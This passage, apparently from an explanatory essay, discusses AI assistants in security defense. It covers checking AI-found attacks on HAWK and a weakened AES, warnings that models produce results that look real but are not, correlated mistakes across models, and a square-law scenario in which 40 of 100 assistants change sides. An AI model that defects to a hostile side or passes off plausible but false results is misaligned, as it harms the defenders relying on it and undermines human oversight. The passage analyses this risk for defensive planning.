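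A defender can sometimes make up for a weaker assistant by checking answers instead of finding them. Anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code to see whether it recovered a key. But Claude also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method, and that attack would take far too long to run. Claude found it in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Green warns that models are much better at producing results that look real than results that are real. A human-AI team that checks everything can therefore be much slower than an AI that does not wait for people, but if the team stops checking, it has to trust its assistants.

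Using several assistants helps only if they make different mistakes. Saarinen has models from different companies check each other's work because they were trained differently. If three assistants each overlook one attack in ten, and their oversights are independent, all three will miss only one in a thousand. If they all overlook the same attacks, they will still miss one in ten. Different Go programs often share weaknesses, as do different language models, so defenders should not count on assistants' mistakes being independent.

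The worst case is an assistant that helps the other side. Suppose people have 100 AI assistants against 20 hostile AIs of equal quality, and the square law applies. People then have a 25-to-1 advantage in fighting strength, since 100² is 25 times 20². If 40 assistants merely stop working, the remaining 60 still have a nine-to-one advantage. If those 40 change sides instead, each side has 60. People would therefore keep the nine-to-one advantage if they could identify the 40 disloyal assistants and switch them off before they changed sides.
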